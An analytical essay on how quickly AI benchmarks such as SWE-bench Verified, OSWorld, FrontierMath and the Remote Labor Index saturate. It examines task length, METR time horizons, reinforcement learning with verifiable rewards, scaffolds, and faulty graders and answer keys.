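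The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* used Epoch AI's code to estimate that a 50% score on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 and a 95% score to 176. A logistic curve through those two estimates has a slope of 0.20 per ECI point. On this curve, a model with an ECI of 146, the level of Grok 4 when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, would score 4%. The best model at launch scored about 5%.

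The curve predicts the rise in Tier 4 scores less well. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the ECI rose by about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, going from 13% to 88% on Tier 4 would take 13 months, but it took eight. Models may have improved faster at mathematics than in general, and the corrected problems in version 2 of the test also raised scores.

SWE-bench Verified scores fit poorly on a single scale of general capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for programming.

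### METR's time horizon

METR measures task difficulty in human working time, which has an everyday meaning, unlike an ECI point. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as each task's length. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

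GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, but that is not a sharp boundary. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length therefore vary widely in difficulty.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier doubling time as four months and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgement.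 For example, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

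### From task length to months

Suppose a benchmark's tasks take humans from 4 to 256 minutes, a range of *w* = 6 doublings, with equal numbers of tasks in each doubling. If models solve every task shorter than their horizon and none longer, and the horizon doubles every *d* = 4 months, scores rise from 0% to 100% in 24 months. The middle 80% of the climb takes 0.8 × *w* × *d*, or about 19 months. If every task were eight times as long, the climb would start a year later and take the same amount of time.

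For SWE-bench Verified, the annotators estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. Brand and Denain give the results:

| Estimated time | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% |
| Over 4 hours | Three tasks |

If the shortest fixes take about two minutes and the tasks are evenly spread within each bracket on a logarithmic scale, the middle 80% take between about 3 minutes and just under an hour. That range spans roughly four doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate of 4.3 months per doubling.

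The actual climb took longer. GPT-4 solved about 12% of the full SWE-bench in April 2024, and the first score above 90% on Verified came 24 months later. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, so Verified alone is a cleaner test of the rule. The first Verified score was 33.2%, and the rise from there to 90% corresponds to only about 2.4 doublings of task length. The rule predicts that this rise would take ten months, but it took just under 20.

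Most of the error comes from assuming a sharp boundary at the horizon. In METR's data, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8 on average. With that gradual decline, the rise from 33% to 90% requires the horizon to double about 5.6 times, which takes 24 months at 4.3 months per doubling. The time the rise actually took implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had found an even shorter doubling time, under three months, using Verified's tasks and time estimates.

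The revised calculation gets the total time roughly right but misses the slowdown in the middle. It predicts about 82% for GPT-5, which scored 74.9%. It also predicts that GPT-5.2, with a horizon of about six hours, would bring scores to 90% in December 2025, and that Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, would score 94% in February 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Even with a horizon of five hours, the low end of METR's range for Opus 4.6, the prediction would be 89%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. Task length cannot explain the slowdown, because the horizon kept growing during it.

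Other forecasters also expected faster progress on SWE-bench Verified. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that scores in the AI 2027 scenario reached 85% by the end of August 2025. Actual scores passed 85% more than seven months later.

The time estimates are uncertain. METR had engineers fix six of the issues, including four that annotators had put at under 15 minutes. Those four took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a range of more than three doublings within a single bracket. The tasks may therefore vary in length more than the estimates suggest, which would make the climb longer, though four tasks are too few to say by how much. If the annotators had instead underestimated every task by the same factor, the climb would have come later but not taken longer.

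The time a task takes humans also may not translate evenly into difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between the two. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then increased steadily. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

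Annotators estimated that about two-thirds of Verified's tasks would take under 30 minutes, so on Fithian's account scores should rise quickly to around 65% and then slow down. The record for publicly available models followed this pattern, rising from 33% to 64% in six months and then taking another nine to reach 81%. The match may be partly luck, because METR's testers did not know the code in advance and would probably have needed longer than the annotators estimated. Fithian's account also doesn't explain the jump to 93.9%.

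### Where human time misleads

In April 2024 GPT-4 scored about 12% on both SWE-bench and OSWorld, although the median OSWorld task takes a person 112 seconds, compared with roughly 20 minutes for SWE-bench Verified. Scores took a similar time to reach 90% on both, 27 months on OSWorld and 30 on SWE-bench. If human time alone set the difficulty, that tenfold gap in task length would have put OSWorld more than a year ahead.

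METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks. On tests of science, mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR described computer use as about two years behind. A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, or 23 to 29 months at 4.3 months per doubling.

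The OSWorld estimate is rough. METR had only overall scores for that benchmark, so it assumed that success declined with task length as steeply as in its own tests. It suggests that poor tools could be one reason for the short horizons, since most of the early failures Xie and colleagues sampled involved misplaced clicks. Clicking on the right spot takes people little effort, so the time they take doesn't reflect how hard it is for a model.

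FrontierMath, by contrast, saturated faster than task length would predict. Suppose a typical Tier 4 problem takes a specialist one 40-hour week, a low estimate, since problems can take several weeks. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, models would reach 40 hours, and therefore 50% on Tier 4, in about September 2026. Even if every problem took exactly a week, they would not reach 90% until early 2028, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

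A model can probably skip much of the work that takes a specialist a week on a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem, because it has trained on the literature and only has to give a final answer. METR's time horizons come mainly from software tasks, and an hour of mathematics and an hour of programming may not be equally hard for a model.

FrontierMath scores still rose in step with METR's time horizons for software tasks. Epoch AI found that the scores explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of those horizons, though only about ten models had both results. GPQA Diamond scores explained 75%. SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average would have, even though it is the only programming test of the three. A benchmark can therefore track general progress well even when the time its tasks take humans is useless for predicting dates, and the reverse also seems possible.

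METR found other measures of task size that also predict difficulty poorly. The price of a freelance programming job in the benchmark SWE-Lancer did not significantly predict whether o1 could do it, and the length of a video was a poor predictor of how hard the questions about it were. On GPQA Diamond, the time people took to answer a question predicted its difficulty for weaker models but hardly at all for the strongest.

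### Does it help to start near zero?

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, advises benchmark designers to make scores as low as possible at launch. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. It also attributes to Press a "-200%" mindset, which means writing questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

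The results for the benchmarks discussed so far give this advice little support as a way to make a test last:

| Benchmark | First score | Months to 50% | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% | 14 | 30 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | under 2% | about 17 | 22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 11 | 14 |
| OSWorld | 12.24% | 16 | 27 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% | 15 | Not reached after 20 |
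| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 4 | 20 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 4 | 24 |

The three benchmarks that started below 10% took an average of 22 months to reach 90%, compared with 24 months for OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, which started higher. Humanity's Last Exam also started above 10%, but it still had the most headroom in September 2026. A low start delayed the 50% mark, but on FrontierMath, scores then rose quickly enough to make up for the delay.

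Seven benchmarks are too few to rule out a benefit, and their first scores don't measure difficulty equally well. For example, Claude 2's 1.96% on SWE-bench came from a single reply without tools.

A score near zero is also a poor measure of how far the tasks are beyond current models. On the curve for Tier 4, a benchmark that starts at 0.1% would take about 16 months longer to saturate than one that starts at 10%. But version 1 of Tier 4 had only 48 scored problems, so the lowest possible score above zero was 2%. Two benchmarks could differ in difficulty by a year or more of progress even if every model scores zero on both at launch. The "-200%" rule makes sense as a reminder of this difference, but a designer cannot check it by running today's models.

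How designers obtain a low starting score also matters. shash42's *What does your benchmark actually measure?* describes a designer who tests a model, discards the 70% of questions it gets right and launches with the rest, so the model scores 0%. If its mistakes were random, a new model of the same ability would score 70%. Real mistakes are less random than that, but even a little randomness makes later progress look faster than it is. Benchmarks filtered this way don't always saturate quickly. Humanity's Last Exam did not, although its organisers also removed questions that leading models could answer.

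Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, argued that models should fail a benchmark at first, as code fails a test for a feature that programmers have yet to write, because this directs research towards the weakness. He praised SWE-bench as an example when its top two entries scored 12.5% and 3.8%. If he is right, low initial scores help attract the research that saturates the benchmark.

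Building a benchmark on which models start at zero has also become harder. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Burnham says this used to be too easy. His colleague Tom Adamczewski describes building MirrorCode, in which models recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. He meant it to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before its release. Burnham recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest.

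### The cost of a wider spread

A benchmark takes longer to saturate if its tasks span a wider range of difficulty, but its scores are less precise. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains this trade-off using a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test can detect small differences between models near that level but almost no differences elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely lets the test cover more models but leaves few questions suited to any one of them.

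METR's tasks run from a couple of seconds to about 30 hours, a range of nearly 16 doublings, and can place models as far apart as GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 on one scale. But the best models could already handle most of that range when METR published the first results in March 2025, and only the longer tasks that remained could extend the test's life. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which is 4.6 doublings longer. At 4.3 months per doubling, models would reach that limit 20 months after o1. METR posted the warning in May 2026, 17 months after o1's release.

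By then, very few tasks were hard enough to test the leading models. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would fix this, but METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

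## How automatic grading, scaffolds and compute speed the climb

Automatic grading may be part of the reason FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated so quickly, which task length alone cannot explain. A program that can grade a model's answers on a benchmark can also grade its practice attempts, so developers can train models on similar tasks. Better scaffolds and more computing power also raise scores without changing the model.

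### How a grader becomes a trainer

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Researchers call a reward verifiable when a program can decide what counts as success. One round of training works like this:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same task, often eight.
2. A program runs hidden tests on each attempted bug fix. For a mathematics problem, it compares each answer with the key.
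3. An attempt that passes earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat the choices in above-average attempts and less likely to repeat those in the rest.

Widely used algorithms measure "above average" by the advantage of each attempt *i*, calculated from its reward *R<sub>i</sub>* and the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards:

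*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − mean(*R*))/sd(*R*)

If two of eight attempts pass, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to fix the bug or say which of its steps helped.

If all eight attempts at a task fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) gives the chance of this as *q*<sup>8</sup> + (1 − *q*)<sup>8</sup>, where *q* is the model's success rate. By this formula, a model that succeeds 1% of the time learns nothing from 92% of its groups of eight attempts. That share falls to 43% at a success rate of 10%, and to 6% at 30%. Training should therefore speed up once a model can occasionally solve a type of task, which could help explain why scores stayed near zero for a while and then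 rose steeply.

Partial credit also reduces the number of wasted groups. Mehta and colleagues reward the share of new tests that a patch passes, but give nothing if it breaks an existing feature. A patch that passes 3 of 12 new tests earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but fails one old test earns zero.

In an early 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that this kind of training would make models superhuman first at tasks whose answers are easy to check, if the models' original training data also covered the subject. It gave a robot loading a dishwasher as an example of a poor fit, because each attempt takes minutes and feedback is scarce. Epoch AI predicted that reliable computer-control agents would arrive significantly later than strong mathematical reasoning.

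Benchmark scores did not follow that order. OSWorld scores passed 90% in July 2026, two months before scores on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 did. But the prediction was about agents that could replace office workers, whereas most OSWorld tasks take a person a couple of minutes. A script also checks the result of every OSWorld task, so its fast saturation fits the essay's reasoning better than the essay's forecast.

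### Practice tasks in the SWE-bench format

SWE-bench originally came with about 19,000 training examples, but they lacked working software environments, so a program could not test new attempts at them. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built environments for 2,438 other tasks from 11 projects that SWE-bench does not use. The work took about 200 hours of human labour.

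Later teams automated most of the work of building tasks. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) set up each project once, used language models and simple programs to break its code, and kept the changes that made existing tests fail. This produced about 50,000 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to turn real pull requests into 807,693 tasks for training Alibaba's Qwen models. The agent had to write a test script that failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code. A second check rejected scripts that only searched the files for expected text.

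The table shows what training on these collections did for SWE-bench Verified scores. The Scale-SWE result comes from *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026).

| Collection | Published | Model trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32B | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-smith | April 2025 | Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32B | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Scale-SWE | February 2026 | Qwen3, 30B | 22.0% | 64.0% |
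| SWE-Universe | February 2026 | Qwen3-Next, 80B | 50.3% | over 61% |

Some of these gains came from copying stronger models. Pan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their tasks, kept 491 attempts that passed the tests, and trained the smaller Qwen model to imitate them. When they added the trained model's own successful attempts, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes another case in which a reliable grader was not enough. A team tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on about 280 SWE-bench tasks and failed.

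Reinforcement learning has worked better with stronger starting models and more tasks. Chen and colleagues used it to raise a Qwen model's score from about 32% to 42% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Mehta and colleagues trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks and tested it on six benchmarks. None of the six shared a task with the training set, and four came out after the training tasks had been collected. The model's score rose on all six, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. The largest gain was on a benchmark of only 20 tasks, where the model went from solving one to solving five. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark once.

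The original Kimi model's failures suggest what the model later learned from training. On one benchmark, the original model's median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the cases Mehta and colleagues read, the trained model was better at checking every requirement and not breaking existing features. These habits help on almost any task with hidden tests, so a model that has learned them already has an advantage on a new benchmark in the same format, even though the tasks are new.

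Models can also learn the quirks of the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. One issue called for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Of the six that failed, four failed only because of the wording.

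In that study, reinforcement learning on 512 of the original tasks raised a recent 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.2% to 60.2% on 397 Verified tasks. With audited tasks, the score reached 62.6%. Two years earlier, Pan and colleagues had gained 13.6 points from the same collection, but their model started at 7.0%. Later Qwen models have probably already learned much of what they could learn from such tasks.

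Developers use this method on models meant for general release. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 were trained with test results as feedback, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists SWE-Gym and SWE-smith among its sources of tasks. But none of these studies trained a Claude model, so they cannot show how much of Anthropic's record on Verified came from such training.

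### Higher scores from the same model

The scaffold can matter as much as months of model development. Yang and colleagues list GPT-4o at 23.0% on Verified with the SWE-agent scaffold and 38.8% with the Agentless scaffold. Scores also rose after Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade, though Epoch gave no figure for the increase. Its scaffold now provides file-editing tools in the formats OpenAI and Anthropic use and reminds the model of its remaining token budget after every turn. Models almost never reach the new token limit, so running out of tokens no longer holds scores down.

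The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* measures how much the scaffold affects scores on SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. It compares a plain scaffold that offers only a command line with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% on the plain scaffold and 54.7% in Codex, a gap of 4 points. The gap was 12 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 15 for the still smaller GPT-5.4 nano and 25 for the older GPT-5.

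A plain scaffold doesn't always lower scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on CAIS's, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. The choice of scaffold also changes which company leads. Opus 4.6 was 6 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in CAIS's test but 4 points behind in the developers' own figures.

Larger discrepancies appear in developers' launch tables, which often mix results from several sources. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Different scaffolds, tools, budgets or test versions could all contribute to such a gap.

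Extra attempts help too, but only if something can pick out the good ones. On OSWorld, choosing among ten attempts raised Agent S3's score from 62.6% to 69.9%. Pan and colleagues' SWE-Gym model solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt and 42.8% in at least one of sixteen. The model cannot see the hidden tests during a benchmark run, so the team trained a second model to predict which attempt would pass. Its choices raised the score from 20.6% to 32.0%, about half of the possible gain.

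*R2E-Gym* (2025) reports 51% on Verified for a system that combines training with this kind of selection. Yang and colleagues list the trained model at 34.4% without selection, so about 17 of those points came from extra compute at test time.

On FrontierMath, GPT-5 gained about four percentage points when its token limit rose tenfold. It had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so the higher limit probably accounts for at most three of those points. Extra compute may have helped the preview version of o3 more.

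These effects can move a milestone by months, but they do not account for most of the climb. With SWE-agent as the scaffold for both models, Yang and colleagues list GPT-4o at 23.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, at 58.2%. On Vals AI's standard scaffold, scores rose from 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. Newer models also seem to depend less on a good scaffold, perhaps because developers train them inside one. Chen and colleagues, for example, collected their practice attempts with five scaffolds.

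### Work that people grade

If automatic grading sped up the climb, scores should rise more slowly on work that only people can judge. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, any files the work needs and the freelancer's finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

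Three people compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but some work met every item and still fell short of professional standards.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Reviewers judged 45.6% of the AI systems' submissions to be of poor quality and 35.7% incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted files. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its launch announcement. It listed about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the rise from there to 41.3% depends on a single model.

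Measured from release, that is about as fast as scores rose on the automatically graded benchmarks:

| Benchmark | First score | About 13 months later |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% | 49.0%, on the easier Verified subset |
| OSWorld | 12.24% | 33–44% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | under 2% | 40.7% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% |

The OSWorld range covers scores from January to July 2025. The models tested on the Remote Labor Index have also been stronger than those tested on each of the other benchmarks in its first year. While the best score on the index rose by 39 points, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by 85.

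The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are much longer than SWE-bench or OSWorld tasks, and METR's time horizons allow a rough correction for that. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Given how steeply success falls with task length in METR's data, it should complete about 20% of tasks as long as the median project, but it completed only 1.7% of the projects. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which implies about 50% success on tasks as long as the median project, yet nine months later the best score on the index was still 41.3%.

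Freelance projects are therefore harder for models than software tasks of the same length, and scores on them have risen later. The reason may be the type of work rather than human grading. Many of the projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional design, and models often could not check such work or correct their mistakes. Most of the early successes were in audio, images, writing and code for web graphics. Testing the effect of human grading would require two sets of similar work, one graded by people and the other by a program.

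### Is the gap widening?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think tests with easily checked answers give a misleading picture of whether it can automate AI research. In their own first trials, leading AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. METR's staff had a similar experience with evaluations that models designed.

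Both results support the claim that a gap exists. Researchers would have to measure open-ended work at least twice to show that the gap is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues have reported only a first round.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is the strongest evidence against a widening gap, because people had to grade the work. But a freelance project is less open-ended than research, because the client has already decided what to make and the grader can compare the result with a finished example.

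Whether the gap has grown also depends on how one measures it. If METR's trend continued after February 2026, the best models in November should have completed about 78% of software tasks as long as the median freelance project. The gap between this predicted rate and the best score on the Remote Labor Index grew from about 18 percentage points at the index's launch to 37. In odds (successes per failure), the gap shrank from tenfold to fivefold. The 78% is an extrapolation to a time horizon of about 50 hours, but METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours.

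## How faulty tests and answer keys distort the curves

An automatic grader can reject correct work, which lowers scores and can create a plateau while models are still improving. It can also accept incomplete work, which makes models look better than they are.

A simple formula shows how the two errors bend a curve. Suppose a model does a share *p* of the tasks correctly, and the grader rejects a share *r* of correct work and accepts a share *a* of incorrect work. Then:

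score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

A perfect model scores 1 − *r*, and a model that gets nothing right scores *a*. Strict grading lowers strong models' scores the most. If *r* is 16%, a model that solves 20% of the tasks loses about three points, while one that solves 95% loses 15. The formula assumes that faults are equally common on easy and hard tasks, which may not be true. But it explains how serious faults can go unnoticed while scores are low.

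OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the successor. Epoch AI reviewed FrontierMath, and XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 often-failed tasks out of 500 | 82 faulty tasks | 16% |
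| SWE-bench Pro | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 | 200 faulty tasks (agents), 249 (engineers) | 27%, 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 problems | 147 problems with errors | 42% |
| OSWorld | Users' reports on 369 tasks | Over 300 issues | Not counted by task |

The percentages are not directly comparable because OpenAI closely examined only tasks it already had reason to doubt and each team defined faults differently.

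### SWE-bench Verified: passing tasks that should be impossible

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on Verified and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) extremely difficult or impossible to pass even with a correct fix, although all 82 had passed the 2024 screening. In 49 of them, the tests required details of the code that the issue did not specify. In 26, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

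One faulty task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had filed an issue asking for its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the test file crashes on the import before it checks anything.

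The other common fault is tests that cover more than the task describes. One SymPy task describes only a missing result from the function `nthroot_mod`, but the human fix resolved three separate issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested repair but failed the tests for the other two issues.

Removing the 82 faulty tasks leaves 418 of 500, so a model that could pass only sound tasks would score at most 83.6%. The 362 tasks outside the audit don't lower this ceiling, because o3 solved them consistently. OpenAI did not calculate the ceiling itself, but it follows from OpenAI's counts.

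The plateau near 81% in the winter of 2025–26 was just below that ceiling, but models may still have been failing dozens of sound tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If Claude Opus 4.5 passed as many, its record of 80.9% consisted of about 374 sound tasks and 31 faulty ones, and it failed 44 sound tasks and 51 faulty ones. On that assumption, faulty tests caused only about half of the failures at the plateau, and models still had room to improve on the rest.

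Later scores went well past the supposed ceiling. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0%, or 480 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 sound tasks, it must have passed at least 62 of the 82 faulty ones. The same calculation gives at least 64 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 63 for GPT-5.6 Sol on Vals AI's scaffold, so this was not limited to Anthropic's models or its testing.

These tasks can't all have been impossible. Pylint's code already contained a function called `get_visibility`, so a model could reasonably guess the name `get_annotation` for a related one. A model that repaired all of `nthroot_mod` instead of just the reported fault could pass the SymPy tests. Models may also have remembered the published fixes. Whatever the explanation, at least 13% of Opus 5's passes were on tasks where OpenAI's reviewers expected a correct fix to fail, so the last 12 points of the curve are poor evidence of better bug-fixing.

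### SWE-bench Pro: where the reviewers disagreed

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from those a programmer could fill by following the project's conventions. A researcher read the agents' reports and made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks faulty.

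Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged it before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 faulty tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Some of the faulty tasks have tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass, so that estimate does not imply a ceiling of 70%. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agents did so in 30 (4.1%). Excluding these leaves 180 tasks in the engineers' review and 170 in the agents' review where a correct solution might fail. The two reviews therefore imply similar ceilings, 75% and 77%, and most of their disagreement was about lenient tests.

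The best model had already scored 80.3%, passing 587 tasks. By the same reasoning as for Verified, it must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose tests would be expected to reject correct work. The true number of faulty tasks could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

OpenAI traces the problem to how both benchmarks collect their tasks. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers. They don't design the tests to accept every other valid solution.

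### OSWorld: tests that go out of date

Xie and colleagues spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld in four rounds before its release. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI still reported about 300 issues over the next 15 months, and a team of about ten people spent two months fixing them. Several issues can concern the same task, so the total doesn't show what share of tasks were faulty.

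Many of the graders had rejected correct work. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which had an empty line between them. The grader should have accepted the document whether or not the spacing of that empty line changed. Other graders rejected spreadsheet formulas equivalent to the expected one. The authors had also marked some tasks as infeasible because they had not thought of a solution. For example, the background in a code editor can be changed by installing an extension.

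Other faults developed after release. Speedtest.net removed the option to export results, which one task depended on, and shopping sites began to block automated visitors. XLANG Lab replaced some websites, extended booking dates and marked the tasks most likely to break again.

The lab changed the grader instead of the instruction where it could. The three models with scores on both versions did slightly worse afterwards, even though fairer graders should raise scores. The old graders may still have been unfair. Those models had low scores, and if graders reject a tenth of correct work, a model that does 30% of the tasks correctly loses only three points. Other changes to the tasks or test conditions could easily outweigh the gain from fixing this.

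### FrontierMath: wrong answers that looked like hard problems

Epoch AI's early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were far too low. When it introduced the benchmark, Epoch AI reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 5% of problems. It later put the rate at 7%. In October 2025 it used 10% as a cautious assumption, though it then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

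In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch AI announced errors in 42% of the problems, more than four times the rate it had cautiously assumed. In Tiers 1 to 3, 43% of the problems had errors, and Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed five. In Tier 4, 38% had errors, and it corrected 12 and removed seven.

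Errors had already appeared in FrontierMath's public problems. The first sample problem that Epoch AI published contained a formula that made no sense, as the problem's author confirms in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Apparently no one reported the flaw until a reader wrote to him. Another public problem was not worded as its author had intended, so several models answered the question correctly as written, but their answers did not match the key.

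In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The grader for one had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and from several versions of GPT-5.2. The other had a faulty problem statement, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch AI corrected the wording. When every model fails a problem, the results don't show whether the problem is hard or its answer key is wrong. Stronger models make such errors easier to find because they give correct answers that the grader rejects.

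#### Had models already solved most of the sound problems?

In October 2025, Epoch AI made 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 to find out how many of the problems existing models could solve. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and 46% were solved in at least one run. The gain from each doubling of the number of runs shrank, from 5.4 percentage points for the first to 1.5 for the last, so Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, however many runs it made.

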